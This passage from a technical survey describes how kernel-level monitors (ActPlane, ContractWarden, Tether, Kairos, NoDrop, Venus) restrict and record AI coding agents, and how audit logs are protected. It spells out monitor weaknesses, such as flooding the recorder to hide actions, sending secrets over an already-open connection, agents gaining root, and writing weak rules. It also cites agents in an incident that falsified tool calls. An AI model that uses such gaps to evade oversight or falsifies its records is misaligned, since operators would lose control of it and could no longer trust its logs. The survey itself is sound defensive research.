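Two-thirds of the clauses therefore only advise the agent. A rule that compiles is valid, but it may not match the original instruction. Other language models checked all the translations, and people reviewed 100 of them. The cost comparison leaves out the time this review took.

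A separate test is better evidence of how good such rules are. A Claude Code agent translated 38 policies into rules, which Zheng and colleagues ran on 190 short agent sessions. ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 sessions that complied with the policies, in 17 cases because the rule was too broad. It also failed to correct 28 of the 114 violations. After the translating agent saw evidence from those failures and revised its rules once, ActPlane corrected 26 of the 28. The second run used the same sessions as the revision, so the improvement on new sessions would probably be smaller. Still, it seems that a rule's author can fix such mistakes after seeing an example.

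A compromised agent could write weak rules on purpose. Zheng and colleagues therefore base security on the rules already in force when the agent starts, and treat the rules it writes as an aid for a cooperative agent.

In *ContractWarden*, a model proposes an action for each item on the list, and a person confirms or changes each one. The software rejects a contract that leaves out an item or adds an unknown one. ContractWarden protects only the files on the list, so the person still has to list the right ones. Confirming actions also takes attention, and Claude Code users became less attentive as prompts accumulated. One contract per task should be less tiring than a prompt for every command, but nobody has studied how well people judge these contracts.

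### When labels spread too far

The main objection to such rules is *over-labelling*, where labels spread to objects that contain no data from the source and the monitor then refuses harmless actions. All the systems here are prone to it because they treat each process as a black box.

In Tether's tests, 17 of the 74 harmless sessions that it stopped involved commands such as `grep -r`, which searches every file under a folder. The search opened secret files, so Tether treated the agent as having read them. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring system calls. Tether stopped most of the other sessions because the agent edited protected files without being asked to, which a user might well want to know about.

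Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can be a nuisance because attacks are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 sessions are attacks, a monitor that stops every attack and 5% of the harmless sessions would stop about 510 sessions, about 500 of them harmless. People who learn that 98% of refusals are mistakes are likely to switch the monitor off.

One remedy is to describe actions more exactly, as Tether does when it distinguishes between copying data across files and reading it into the session. Another, suggested by Pasquier and colleagues, is to remove false connections by recording what happens inside programs, which works for an image converter but not for a language model.

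Declassification could also help in long sessions. ActPlane's language lets a policy author name a program that may remove a label, such as a script that deletes passwords from a log. The script then becomes part of the trusted computing base, because a bug in it could expose the passwords. None of the 607 translated policies used this feature, so there is little evidence yet on how well it works with agents.

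Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which they say clears inherited labels. This seems to conflict with ActPlane's rule that a child process inherits its parent's labels. An agent that could lose a label this way could escape any rule that depends on it. Starting a new session is safer. If the monitor keeps the labels on files, the old session's notes remain labelled, and the new session picks up the label only if it reads them.

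Over-labelling is also less of a problem when few things have labels. A label on `.env` affects only processes that touch that file or something derived from it. A label on everything from the web would reach most agents' sessions within minutes, and a rule that then blocked all network use would make those agents nearly useless. Only about 16% of the translated policies labelled files, so most of what projects ask for doesn't require tracing file contents. The policies that do require it include some of the most important for security, such as keeping `.env` off the network.

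### Recording and refusing call for different labels

Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, labels a parent process when its labelled child exits, whereas ContractWarden leaves the parent's state unchanged. In 30 test runs of ContractWarden, the exit of a network-restricted child never restricted the parent. In another 30 runs, one child process read a protected file and lost network access, while its sibling could still connect.

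Agent-Warden uses its labels only to record activity, while ContractWarden uses them to restrict programs. In Agent-Warden, a false edge wastes some of an investigator's time, but a missing edge can hide the rest of a chain. If ContractWarden copied restrictions from child to parent, the restrictions on one helper program that read `.env` could spread to the shell that started it and to every program the shell started afterwards.

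ContractWarden also has less need for the exit rule, which makes up for Agent-Warden's lack of pipe records. ContractWarden follows pipes directly, so a parent gets the label when it reads its child's output. The parent can still read the child's exit code, a small number that could carry a little information.

ContractWarden applies labels more readily than Agent-Warden in one respect. It labels a file as soon as a restricted process gets permission to write to it, even if the process never writes, while Agent-Warden labels nothing until at least one byte has moved. A monitor that waited for the data to move might apply the label too late to stop the next step. An operator who wants both a full record and few wrongful refusals would probably have to keep two sets of labels.

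ContractWarden's formula follows data through pipes, which causes a problem for agents. If the agent runs `cat .env` and the harness collects the output through a pipe, the network restriction applies to the harness too. The harness could then no longer contact a model on another computer, because ContractWarden has no list of approved destinations that could exempt the model's provider. Strictly speaking, blocking the connection would be correct, because the harness was about to send the contents of `.env` to that provider.

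## Denying, holding or discarding an action

When an action breaks a rule, the monitor can refuse it, kill the process responsible or only send a warning. It can also let a command run on a copy of the files and decide afterwards which changes to keep. These responses leave the machine in different states, especially when an agent breaks a rule halfway through a command.

### Refusing, killing and warning

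ActPlane's `block`, `kill` and `notify` take effect at different times. `block` stops an operation before the kernel performs it, as with the refused request for `.env` in the earlier example. The kernel reaches an LSM hook, the monitor finds that a rule forbids the operation, and the system call returns `EPERM`. Zheng and colleagues note that because the check happens inside the system call, an attacker has no gap between the check and the operation to exploit.

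`kill` relies on a tracepoint, so ActPlane ends the process only after the operation has happened. In the rule against untested commits, that operation is only the start of `git`, so a prompt kill should still prevent the commit. If the rule concerns writing to a file, the data has already been written. Zheng and colleagues suggest `block` for an agent that writes to the wrong folder by mistake and can try again, and `kill` for a compromised agent that would look for another way. `notify` lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent a message.

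Suppose `refresh_docs.py`, the documentation script from the earlier example, rewrites the files in `docs/`, then edits a protected configuration file, and finally uploads data. If the only rule concerns the configuration file, the results are:

| Response to the configuration edit | `docs/` | Configuration file | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| `block` | Changed | Unchanged | Goes ahead if the script handles the error and continues |
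| `kill` | Changed | Probably changed | Does not happen |
| `notify` | Changed | Changed | Goes ahead |

None of these undoes the changes to `docs/`, so the user may have to clean up after a half-finished command. ActPlane also sends the agent the reason for a refusal, which makes the agent much more likely to comply.

A denied action can still change the system if the hook runs too late. The kernel creates a new file and opens it for writing in separate steps, and ContractWarden checks both. When *ContractWarden* compared the two systems, ActPlane denied the creation of a forbidden file but left an empty one on the disk. This could matter because some programs treat a file's existence as a signal.

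### Installing the contract before the task starts

If a launcher starts an agent and then tells the monitor which rules apply, the agent can act briefly without any rules. ContractWarden closes this gap by making the new process wait:

1. The launcher creates a child process that waits for a signal on a file descriptor. This is the gate.
2. The launcher obtains a *pidfd*, a handle that refers to this particular process and not to its reusable process number.
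3. It sends the pidfd, the contract and the task's identifiers to a privileged background program, the daemon.
4. The daemon checks who sent the message and whether the pidfd matches the process number. It then installs the rules for the listed files and attaches the task's state to the process.
5. The daemon reads the state back to confirm that the kernel has it.
6. The launcher opens the gate, and the child starts the task.

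If any step fails, the child stays behind the gate and ContractWarden reverses what it had installed. Its designers tested six invalid or deliberately broken setups in each of 30 rounds, and the task never started.

An agent may leave programs running in the background when its task ends, so the launcher keeps the task's processes in one control group and removes the rules only when the group is empty. Files may still carry the task's label after that. If ContractWarden reused one of its 64 label positions without extra bookkeeping, the new task's rules could apply to files left by the old one.

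### Checking each send

To keep the contents of `.env` off the network, it might seem enough to check each new connection. But a process can do things in this order:

1. It connects to an outside server. It hasn't read anything confidential, so the monitor allows the connection.
2. It reads `.env` and comes under the network restriction.
3. It sends the contents of `.env` over the connection it already has.

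A monitor that hooks only `connect` runs no check in step 3. Some protocols, such as UDP, also let a program send data without connecting first. ContractWarden therefore checks when a process creates a network socket, when it connects and when it sends. In the tests, a process could send over an open connection before it read a protected file but not afterwards.

The check also has to cover every way of sending. Linux programs can use `send`, `sendto` or `sendmsg`, or `write` to the socket as if it were a file. ContractWarden blocked all four. The version of ActPlane in the comparison had no check at this stage, so its rule for `.env` would stop new connections but not the sequence above. Ordinary programs could easily produce that sequence by accident, since many keep connections open for reuse.

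### Running a command on a copy

Tether avoids half-finished changes by keeping a command's effects away from the real files until it has checked them. Sistla and colleagues credit the general idea to earlier security research, some of it from 2003, on running untrusted programs in isolation. For each command, Tether follows these steps:

1. It mounts OverlayFS, a layered file system, over the machine's directories. The command can read the existing files, but its changes go into a separate scratch directory.
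2. It runs the command and records its system calls with `strace`, a standard Linux tracing tool.
3. If the command sends a network request, a local proxy holds it. Tether translates the system calls so far into actions and checks them against the policy. The proxy then forwards the request or drops it.
4. When the command ends, Tether applies the staged changes to the real files if the policy allows every action. Otherwise it discards them.

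With `refresh_docs.py`, the edit to the configuration file breaks the rule, so Tether drops the upload and discards all the file changes. This leaves the user's project as it was, but the agent has to redo the legitimate work on `docs/`.

Tether needs the proxy as well as the system calls because a system call gives only an IP address, while the proxy can read the URL and contents of an unencrypted request. The prototype decrypts HTTPS traffic only for simulated servers. Tether checks both the IP address and the domain name, so a program can't hide the real destination behind a false name. It treats a request as an upload of every file the process read before sending it, except files that nearly every program reads at startup, which would otherwise appear in the history of every upload.

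Only the file changes are fully reversible. If the script made a permitted upload first and edited the configuration file afterwards, the data would already have left the machine when Tether found the violation. Tether would then discard the new documentation, but an outside server might already have a copy.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of monitors that can only observe a program's steps and stop it before a violation. Let $\sigma$ be an execution, which is a sequence of steps, and let $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ mean that the execution is acceptable. The monitor can't predict what the program will do next, and the program might end at any moment. It therefore can't tolerate an unacceptable beginning $\tau$ in the hope that later steps will put things right, so the policy must reject every continuation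 of $\tau$ as well:

$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma : \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$$

A violation must also show up after a finite number of steps. If $\sigma[..i]$ is the part of the execution up to step $i$, then

$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i : \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$$

A policy that judges each execution separately and meets both conditions is a *safety property*, roughly a requirement that nothing bad ever happens. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

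His example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program if it tries to send a message. The network restriction in ContractWarden works in much the same way, with a state for each process and object. "Run the tests before committing" is also a safety property, because no later action can change the fact that a commit was untested.

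But some instructions to agents are not safety properties. For example, Zheng and colleagues found one that requires the agent to update the software development kit (SDK) whenever it changes the specifications. Just after changing the specifications, the agent hasn't complied but still can, so a monitor that stopped it there would make compliance impossible. One solution is to check at a later action. For a similar instruction, an ActPlane rule warns the agent at `git commit` if it has changed a GraphQL schema, which defines what other programs can request from a service, without rerunning the code generator. A rule that refused the commit would enforce a safety property, though that property would differ slightly from the original instruction.

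Information flow is a more serious problem because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have output if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one execution. Schneider notes that a monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, but that policy may also forbid harmless executions. The wrongful refusals caused by over-labelling are an example. Better tracing can reduce these refusals, but no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly the policy "no information about the secret gets out".

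### Suppressing an action and inserting it later

Some monitors can change a program's actions as well as stop them. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a monitor that receives the actions a program attempts and decides which actions take effect. A *truncation automaton* can only stop the program, like Schneider's monitors. A *suppression automaton* can also drop a single action and let the program continue, and an *insertion automaton* can add actions. An *edit automaton* can do all of these.

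An edit automaton could enforce the instruction about the SDK. When the agent changes the specifications, the automaton suppresses the change and stores it. If the agent then updates the SDK, the automaton inserts the stored change and releases both together. If the session ends first, it releases nothing, so the real project never has one update without the other.

Ligatti and colleagues require two things of a good monitor. *Soundness* means that everything it releases obeys the policy. *Transparency* means that it preserves the meaning of any execution that was already acceptable. If the program attempts $\sigma$ and the monitor releases $\sigma'$, then

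$$\hat{P}(\sigma') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \sigma \cong \sigma'$$

where $\cong$ means that two sequences are equivalent for the system in question. For example, it may not matter which of two files a program opens first. Ligatti and colleagues call this *effective enforcement*. They also define *precise enforcement*, which requires the monitor to accept each action of a valid execution before it considers the next one. This is usually the right standard when a program needs a result before it can continue.

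Holding an action violates precise enforcement by definition, so it works only if the agent can continue without the real result. The monitor can give the agent a private copy of a file that includes the held change, but it can at best make up a reply to a request sent to another company's server.

The policy also has to use the power to discard actions. Tether can discard a whole command after it has run, but Sistla and colleagues say it enforces only safety properties. Its rules judge each action by what came before it, so nothing the agent does later can make up for a violation.

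### Kairos waits for more evidence

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to a 2023 intrusion detector of the same name, uses held actions to gather evidence before deciding. In the paper's example, an agent sets up a code repository by following an online guide. One step is to install a pre-commit hook, a script that `git` runs before each commit. This hook steals the user's private key, but refusing all such hooks would obstruct normal work because many legitimate projects use them.

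Kairos puts the script in a staged copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent makes a commit, the script runs and tries to send the key to an outside server. The policy blocks this, which gives Kairos good evidence for discarding the script.

The agent runs unmodified in a small virtual machine. It can reach the project's files, the network and the user only through channels that Kairos controls. When the agent tries to change a file or send a request, the policy gives one of three answers:

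- **Refuse**, if an explicit rule forbids the action.
- **Release**, if the values that steer the action, such as its destination, come from trusted sources and the data may go to that destination.
- **Defer**, in all other cases.

Kairos decides whether a value comes from a trusted source by comparing its text with values already received from such sources, ignoring capitalization and spaces. An email address in the user's request would pass this test. The method fails if an agent deliberately encodes secret data, and Hempel and colleagues exclude that case from their claims about the policy. They guarantee only that nothing leaves the virtual machine until Kairos releases it. For this guarantee, they count the model's provider as part of the agent, so traffic to the provider passes without a decision.

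How Kairos handles a deferred action depends on whether the agent needs an answer:

| Deferred action | What Kairos does |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Applies the change to a copy that only the agent can use |
| A web request that changes something | Holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| A web request that fetches content | Gets a decision at once, because the agent needs the content |

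A *decision oracle*, either a person or a language model, decides whether to allow each deferred action. It receives the user's task, the record of what the agent has done and the origin of each value. It can't overturn a refusal by the policy, and Kairos treats an unreadable answer as a refusal. If the oracle approves, Kairos applies the changes or sends the request. If not, Kairos discards the changes or request and tells the agent. Without this message, the agent might continue as if the action had succeeded, because Kairos can't erase a stand-in reply from the agent's memory.

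Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three benchmarks of prompt injection. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks, and in AutoDojo the attacker rewrites each injection over several rounds to get past the defence. Each cell gives the result without a defence and then with Kairos:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
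| AgentDyn | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | Not reported |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but completed only 38.0% of tasks when there was no attack. Kairos was slightly less secure but completed far more tasks. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything it would normally defer, it completed only 42.7% of tasks, with no measurable gain in security. The policy therefore seems to provide most of the protection, while the oracle mainly prevents wrongful refusals. The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo came in tasks where the user told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

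These results don't come from testing the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so Hempel and colleagues replaced the real boundary with an adapter that turned each tool call into an event. The policies could then specify which tools were reversible and which argument held the destination, information that isn't available when a script writes a file. Hempel and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

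They also acknowledge a more important gap: none of the benchmarks contains an attack built from steps that each look legitimate, like the planted pre-commit hook. Waiting should help most against this kind of attack, so its main advantage remains untested.

### The costs of waiting

Delaying a decision is hardest when an agent works with an outside service. Suppose the agent creates a support ticket and needs the ticket's number for its next request. Kairos assumes that it can hold a request that changes something and give the agent a stand-in reply, but that reply can't contain the real number. If the agent then tries to send something based on the stand-in reply, Kairos has to decide on the first request before anything leaves the machine, possibly with little new information.

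Repeated holds also make it harder for the agent to finish its work. Under attack on AgentDyn, tasks kept 90% of their usual success rate when they continued past one held action, but 62% when they continued past two or more. The prototype can keep only one set of held changes open, so a second doubtful action forces an early decision on the first. If the oracle rejects the held action, Kairos may also discard legitimate file changes that the agent made afterwards.

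Background processes cause a different problem. An agent may start a development server with one command and test it with the next. Tether pauses any process that outlives its command, then resumes or ends it according to the policy. But `strace` stops when the command ends, so Tether would no longer trace a server it resumed. Sistla and colleagues suggest blocking such processes where the loss of tracing matters, which is safe but would rule out a common way of working. Their stricter policy also blocks connections to databases, because Tether can't yet follow data through a database query.

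Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be undone. A monitor can hold them, but it has to decide by the end of the task, and the decisive evidence may not have appeared by then. If the agent in Hempel and colleagues' example had never made a commit, the planted script would not have run, and the oracle would have had to judge the script without seeing it try to steal the key.

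## Keeping the monitor and its record intact

A monitor can't reliably refuse or hold actions if the agent can switch it off or rewrite its rules. The record also has to survive attempts to change it and periods when the machine produces events faster than the recorder can store them. The enforcing code, the rules, the stream of events and the stored log need different methods of protection, and a failure in one can make protecting the others useless. For example, protecting the stored log doesn't help an auditor find an event that the recorder dropped.

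### What each monitor has to trust

Cui and colleagues trust the kernel, the eBPF verifier, the loader and the hardware that Agent-Warden runs on, but not the agent's own software. *ContractWarden* adds the background program that installs contracts and the person who confirms them to this list. It doesn't claim that people always choose correctly. If somebody marks `.env` as "allow" by mistake, ContractWarden will enforce that choice.

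Zheng and colleagues trust the kernel, ActPlane's enforcement engine (about 1,800 lines of C) and the rules in force before the agent starts. They leave the rule compiler out of the trusted computing base because, they argue, its bugs can weaken only the rules the agent writes for itself. That seems too generous, since the operator's rules also have to go through a compiler, and a mistranslated rule would be wrong from the start.

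All these guarantees end if the agent gains administrator rights. The monitor's programs and labels are in the kernel, where a Linux administrator can normally unload the programs, change their data or load new kernel code. A stricter rule wouldn't help, because the administrator could remove it too. ContractWarden therefore requires that the task has neither root access nor the privileges for managing the kernel. An operator has to check that the agent's account can't run `sudo` without a password or start privileged containers, since either would effectively give it administrator rights.

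### Moving the monitor out of reach

One remedy is to put the monitor where the agent's administrator rights don't apply, such as in the *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines. The hypervisor operates below each virtual machine's kernel, so an agent that becomes root inside a virtual machine can't unload the monitor unless it also escapes from that machine. But the hypervisor handles memory pages, disk blocks and network packets rather than processes and files, so the monitor has to reconstruct which process opened which file. If the agent has taken over the virtual machine's kernel, the data the monitor uses for this may be false.

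A monitor on a separate machine is even harder for an agent to reach, but it captures even less detail. It can control the only route to the network or hold the only credentials, as He and Yu's broker does, but it cannot observe local files.

Trusted hardware solves the narrower problem of confirming that a machine started with the right kernel and monitor. A security chip can store a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each component that the computer loads as it starts, and sign a report of those hashes for somebody elsewhere to check. The report doesn't show that the kernel is free of bugs, or that nobody has compromised it since startup.

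In the Hugging Face incident, a network monitor outside the agents' virtual machine would have kept working even after they gained root access inside it. It seems sensible to combine a detailed recorder inside the virtual machine with a simpler monitor outside.

### Whether the hooks cover every flow

Protecting the monitor's code achieves little if the kernel can move data without calling it. CamFlow, by Pasquier and colleagues, and most of these monitors depend on the LSM hooks, so a missing hook can leave a gap in both rule enforcement and the provenance graph.

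*Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (2020) describes two earlier methods for checking the hooks. The first is static analysis, which examines the kernel's code without running it. During the kernel build, a compiler plugin extracts each function's control-flow graph, a map of the paths that execution can take. The analysis then searches for any feasible path that leads from a system call to an information flow without passing a hook. The second method checks a running kernel and finds misplaced hooks by relying on the fact that most hooks are placed correctly.

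A static analysis can cover paths that no test runs, but "at least one hook" is a modest standard because the hook may not have the information that a rule needs. The analysis also starts from system calls, so it can't cover later changes to a memory-mapped file.

An agent monitor can be incomplete even when the hooks are complete, because it may use only a few of them. ContractWarden attaches to ten LSM hooks, whereas LPM had a counterpart for each of 170. Zheng and colleagues promise only that ActPlane checks every event that reaches one of its configured hooks. A monitor's internal limits can also leave gaps. ContractWarden searches a limited number of parent folders to decide whether a new file is in a protected folder, so its protection stops about 32 levels down.

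### Rules that an agent can add to but not remove

An agent that can't modify the monitor's code might still try to weaken its rules. ActPlane faces this risk because agents write some of its rules and change them as they work. In a trial on 21 coding tasks, the agent responsible for policy submitted 110 changes.

Zheng and colleagues' solution is the *policy domain*, which sets the rules for one process tree. Domains form a hierarchy, and each domain $D$ inherits every rule of its parent:

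$$\text{policy}(D) = \text{policy}(\text{parent}(D)) + \text{local}(D)$$

Suppose the operator's rules block network connections after a process reads `.env` and require passing tests before a commit. The main agent starts a sub-agent to write documentation and adds a rule that the sub-agent may write only under `docs/`. The sub-agent must obey all three rules. The `docs/` rule doesn't affect the main agent or any other agent on the machine.

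An agent submits each change in compiled form to a checker inside the kernel. The checker finds the domain of the process that sent the change, along with the lists of rules and labels that the domain inherited. It accepts a change only if the change leaves all of those intact:

| Change that the sub-agent requests | Result |
|---|---|
| Also forbid writes to `docs/archive/` | Accepted, because it only adds a restriction |
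| Remove the rule about `.env` | Rejected, because the rule is inherited |
| Make the `.env` rule warn instead of block | Rejected, because it changes an inherited effect |
| Create a label that would count as a passing test | Rejected, because it would satisfy the exception in the commit rule |

The commit rule makes an exception for tested code, so an agent that could create the evidence for that exception could in effect remove the rule. The request for a new label could allow this, and it is the easiest request to miss because adding a label looks harmless.

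The most an attacker who controls the agent can do to the rules is stop the agent from adding its own; the operator's rules still apply. However, the checker doesn't protect what a rule refers to, such as a test script that the agent can edit. The prototype's support for changes at run time is also incomplete, and Zheng and colleagues leave further hooks and conditions on the order of events for future work.

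ContractWarden doesn't let a task influence its own rules. Even the model that proposes a contract doesn't need the real file paths, because the privileged software matches the confirmed choices to paths. If an update fails partway, the loader restores the previous rules. A process already under the network restriction stays restricted after the rule is removed, so a task can't escape the restriction by persuading someone to remove the rule.

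### When events arrive faster than the recorder can store them

The record can have gaps even if every hook works. If the program that empties the kernel's event buffer (the collector) falls too far behind, the buffer fills and the recorder has to drop events. Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2027), in *No Provenance Left Behind*, treat this as a failure of the reference monitor itself. Mediation is no longer complete if some accesses are not recorded.

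Even without administrator rights, an intruder could overload the recorder to hide another action. An agent that runs many jobs at once could conceivably overload it by accident.

The harm from a lost event depends on where the monitor makes its decisions. ContractWarden updates its labels and refuses actions inside the hook, and sends a copy of the event to the buffer separately, so a full buffer can leave a refusal out of the log but can't cause the action to be allowed. ContractWarden also counts the events it drops, so an auditor can at least tell that the record is incomplete. A lost event can do much more harm if the monitor is an ordinary program that works out labels from the event stream. If it misses the event in which a process read `.env`, the process gets no label and a later upload goes ahead.

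### NoDrop makes each thread store its own events

In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) blame lost events on the shared collector. Sysdig, LTTng and Linux Audit, three widely used recorders, each use a single thread to collect events from the whole machine. This limits how much they slow other programs, but one very active process can crowd out events from all the others.

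In Jiang and colleagues' overload tests on virtual machines, Sysdig dropped 31% of events with one processor core and 98.5% with 32. Losses rose with more cores because programs produced events on all of them, while Sysdig collected events with only one thread. The researchers also staged an intrusion on an overloaded web server 120 times. Sysdig and Linux Audit failed to record any of the intruder's connection in every run, and LTTng missed it in 107.

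Their own recorder, NoDrop, works differently:

1. The kernel gives each thread its own buffer.
2. When the buffer is full or the thread ends, the kernel pauses the thread.
3. A small piece of recording code runs inside the paused program's memory and stores the events, using that program's share of processor time.
4. The kernel resumes the thread.

With NoDrop, a process that produces a flood of events mainly slows itself down. NoDrop lost no events in the overload tests and recorded the intruder's connection in all 120 runs. It slowed three common server programs by 4% on average, no matter how heavy the overload was.

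This design's weakness is that trusted code runs inside the process it records. That code often needs more privileges than the process has, because a sandboxed program may not be able to write to the log. NoDrop places the code at a random address, gives it separate memory, and guards that memory with a processor feature called memory protection keys. It also delays signals so the program can't interrupt the code. A bug in these protections could give a sandboxed program the code's extra privileges.

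Mao and colleagues also raise practical objections to NoDrop. It supports only old kernels such as Linux 4.15, and it needs Intel's version of memory protection keys. On current kernels, it may try to wait where kernel code must not, which can freeze or crash the machine. It is also a complete recorder, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to keep using Sysdig.

### Venus changes which program runs next

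In Venus, due to appear at the EuroSys conference in April 2027, Mao and colleagues instead modify the *scheduler*, the part of the kernel that decides which process runs next. Venus holds back programs that produce too many events so that the collector can catch up.

Venus sorts processes into four queues. The collector is always in the primary queue. Each of the other queues has a waiting time $\hat{t}_i$, the minimum interval between its turns. If $t_i$ is the time since the queue's last turn, Venus calculates

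$$h_i = \frac{t_i}{\hat{t}_i}$$

and chooses the non-empty queue with the highest value, as long as that value is at least 1. If no queue qualifies, it runs the primary queue. Suppose two queues have waiting times of 2 and 8 milliseconds, and both last ran 6 milliseconds ago. Their values are 3 and 0.75, so Venus takes the next process from the queue with the shorter waiting time.

A small neural network assigns processes to queues, based on information such as how many events a process produces and how much room the buffer has. Mao and colleagues trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which the network tries different choices and learns from a reward:

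$$r = -\frac{E^d_{t+1}}{E_{t+1}} + \frac{C_t}{C_t + C_{t+1} + 1}$$

$E$ is the number of events, $E^d$ is the number dropped, and $C$ measures how long the processor was idle before the process ran. The subscripts $t$ and $t+1$ mark the current and next rounds. The negative part penalises lost events, and the positive part rewards a fall in idle time. Without the positive part, the network could prevent all loss by making every busy program wait.

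The table gives the share of events lost in the tests with the heaviest load. LAVD is an alternative scheduler designed for gaming, and eAudit is a recorder designed to reduce event loss.

| Test | Recorder | Linux's default scheduler | LAVD | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File scan | Sysdig | 39.3% | 98.5% | None observed |
| File scan | eAudit | None observed | 15.1% | None observed |
| Web server | Sysdig | 5.9% | 51.4% | None observed |

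None of the schedulers lost events in the other six tests. One of these, compiling a large program, made about 15,000 system calls per second, compared with 1.1 million in the file scan. An agent's ordinary builds are therefore unlikely to overload a recorder on their own.

The eAudit results also weaken the case for Venus somewhat. Under Linux's default scheduler, eAudit lost nothing in any of these tests, so an operator might avoid losses by choosing a more efficient recorder.

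Venus can slow programs in several ways. In the file-scan and web-server tests with Sysdig, programs took 49% longer on average than under the default scheduler. The comparison slightly favors the default scheduler, because it leaves Sysdig with fewer events to process. Round-trip messages between local processes took more than twice as long with Sysdig and about 20 times as long with eAudit. They still took less than 0.3 milliseconds, which would hardly matter for an agent that waits seconds for its model but might matter for a busy database. In one test, with an overloaded web server in the background, the database Redis got 98% less processor time than under the default scheduler.

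Mao and colleagues give no formal guarantee that Venus records every event, and they tested it on only one virtual machine, with eight cores. Some variants with fewer queues, shorter waiting times or less information seemed to train successfully but then lost more than half of the events in a test. An operator would need to calibrate and test Venus on each new kind of machine. Venus also gives the start of a program the same priority as a routine read, because it treats all events as equally important. If Venus malfunctions, Linux returns to the default scheduler, which keeps the machine running, but events may be lost again.

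### A hash chain with three records

Once a record is on the disk, the remaining danger is that somebody alters or deletes it. A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short value, and with a good one, nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same value. A *hash chain* uses this to connect each record to all the earlier ones. If $r_i$ is record $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

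$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

The chain starts from a fixed value $h_0$. Here is a chain for three events, with invented two-character hashes in place of real ones:

| Record | Event | Input to the hash function | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts Python | `00` and record 1 | `a4` |
| 2 | Python reads `.env` | `a4` and record 2 | `7c` |
| 3 | Python connects to an outside server | `7c` and record 3 | `e1` |

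If an intruder changes record 2 to "Python reads `README.md`", an auditor who recalculates the chain gets a value other than `7c` and knows that somebody has changed the log. The auditor would also notice if record 2 were missing, because the hash of record 3 depends on `7c`.

But anyone can calculate the hashes, so an intruder who can write to the log can change record 2 and then replace both `7c` and `e1`. The new chain is consistent, and so is a chain with record 3 cut off the end. The auditor can detect these changes only by comparing the log with a copy of `e1` kept somewhere the intruder can't reach.

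Even that copy doesn't help if a missing hook or a full buffer kept the recorder from writing record 2. The hash chain would go straight from the start of Python to the outside connection, and every check would succeed.

### Signatures, outside copies and special hardware

A recorder can also sign each hash with a secret key, which prevents an intruder who doesn't have the key from rebuilding the chain. The intruder could still delete the most recent records without being detected. If the key is on the same machine, an agent with administrator rights may be able to use it. Some schemes deal with this by deriving a new key after each record and destroying the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine can then forge new records but not earlier ones.

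A hash shows only that something has changed, while sending each record to another machine also preserves its contents. The receiving machine should accept new records but reject changes to old ones or their deletion. An intruder on the agent's machine can then interfere only with records that haven't been sent yet, so the delay before sending should be short. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which someone with root access exploited a timing gap in the kernel's recorder to hide actions.

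Hardware can protect the log even from an administrator if it accepts new records but gives the computer no way to erase them. Mao and colleagues report that two research designs, HardLog and OmniLog, rely on specialized audit devices. But such a device can store only the records that reach it, so HardLog can still lose events if its recorder gets too little processor time.

### Signed records of what an agent did

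A log of system calls doesn't show who authorised an action or why the agent took it. In 2026, several people proposed record formats for agents through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. One of these formats, Mih's Agent Action Capsule, is a signed record of a single action. The software that runs the agent produces a capsule for every outcome, including actions it blocked and actions that failed. The software can mark an effect as confirmed only if the capsule includes a hash of the response received, so an attempt can't pass as a completed action.

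*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) extends the action capsule with references to the action's authorisation and to a memory log, which shows where the agent's stored information came from. If an agent makes a payment, for example, the capsule shows that the payment went through and the authorisation shows that the agent had permission, but only the memory log could show that the agent acted on a tool's response that should have been in quarantine.

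The capsule format grades a record as standalone, chained or anchored. An anchored record needs a receipt from an outside service that keeps a public log, which does the same job as the outside copy of `e1`.

Rampalli warns that a valid tamper-evident record doesn't prove that the software recorded what actually happened. If the harness had signed the Hugging Face transcripts in which agents falsified tool calls, the signatures would have been valid even though the commands were false.

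Rampalli also notes that publishing the reason for blocking an action could help someone test a policy's limits, so the draft makes the reason optional. An operator worried mainly about mistakes would probably still give the agent the reason, as ActPlane does, but one who expects attacks has grounds to say less.

None of these proposals is a standard. Rampalli's document is the first version of an informational draft. It was published in July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The drafts it builds on are also works in progress. Rampalli's company, Glyphzero, claims no patent on the basic method but may seek patents on extensions to it.

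### When recording fails

Disks fill up, collectors crash and log servers become unreachable. The operator has to decide in advance whether the agent should then stop or continue unrecorded.

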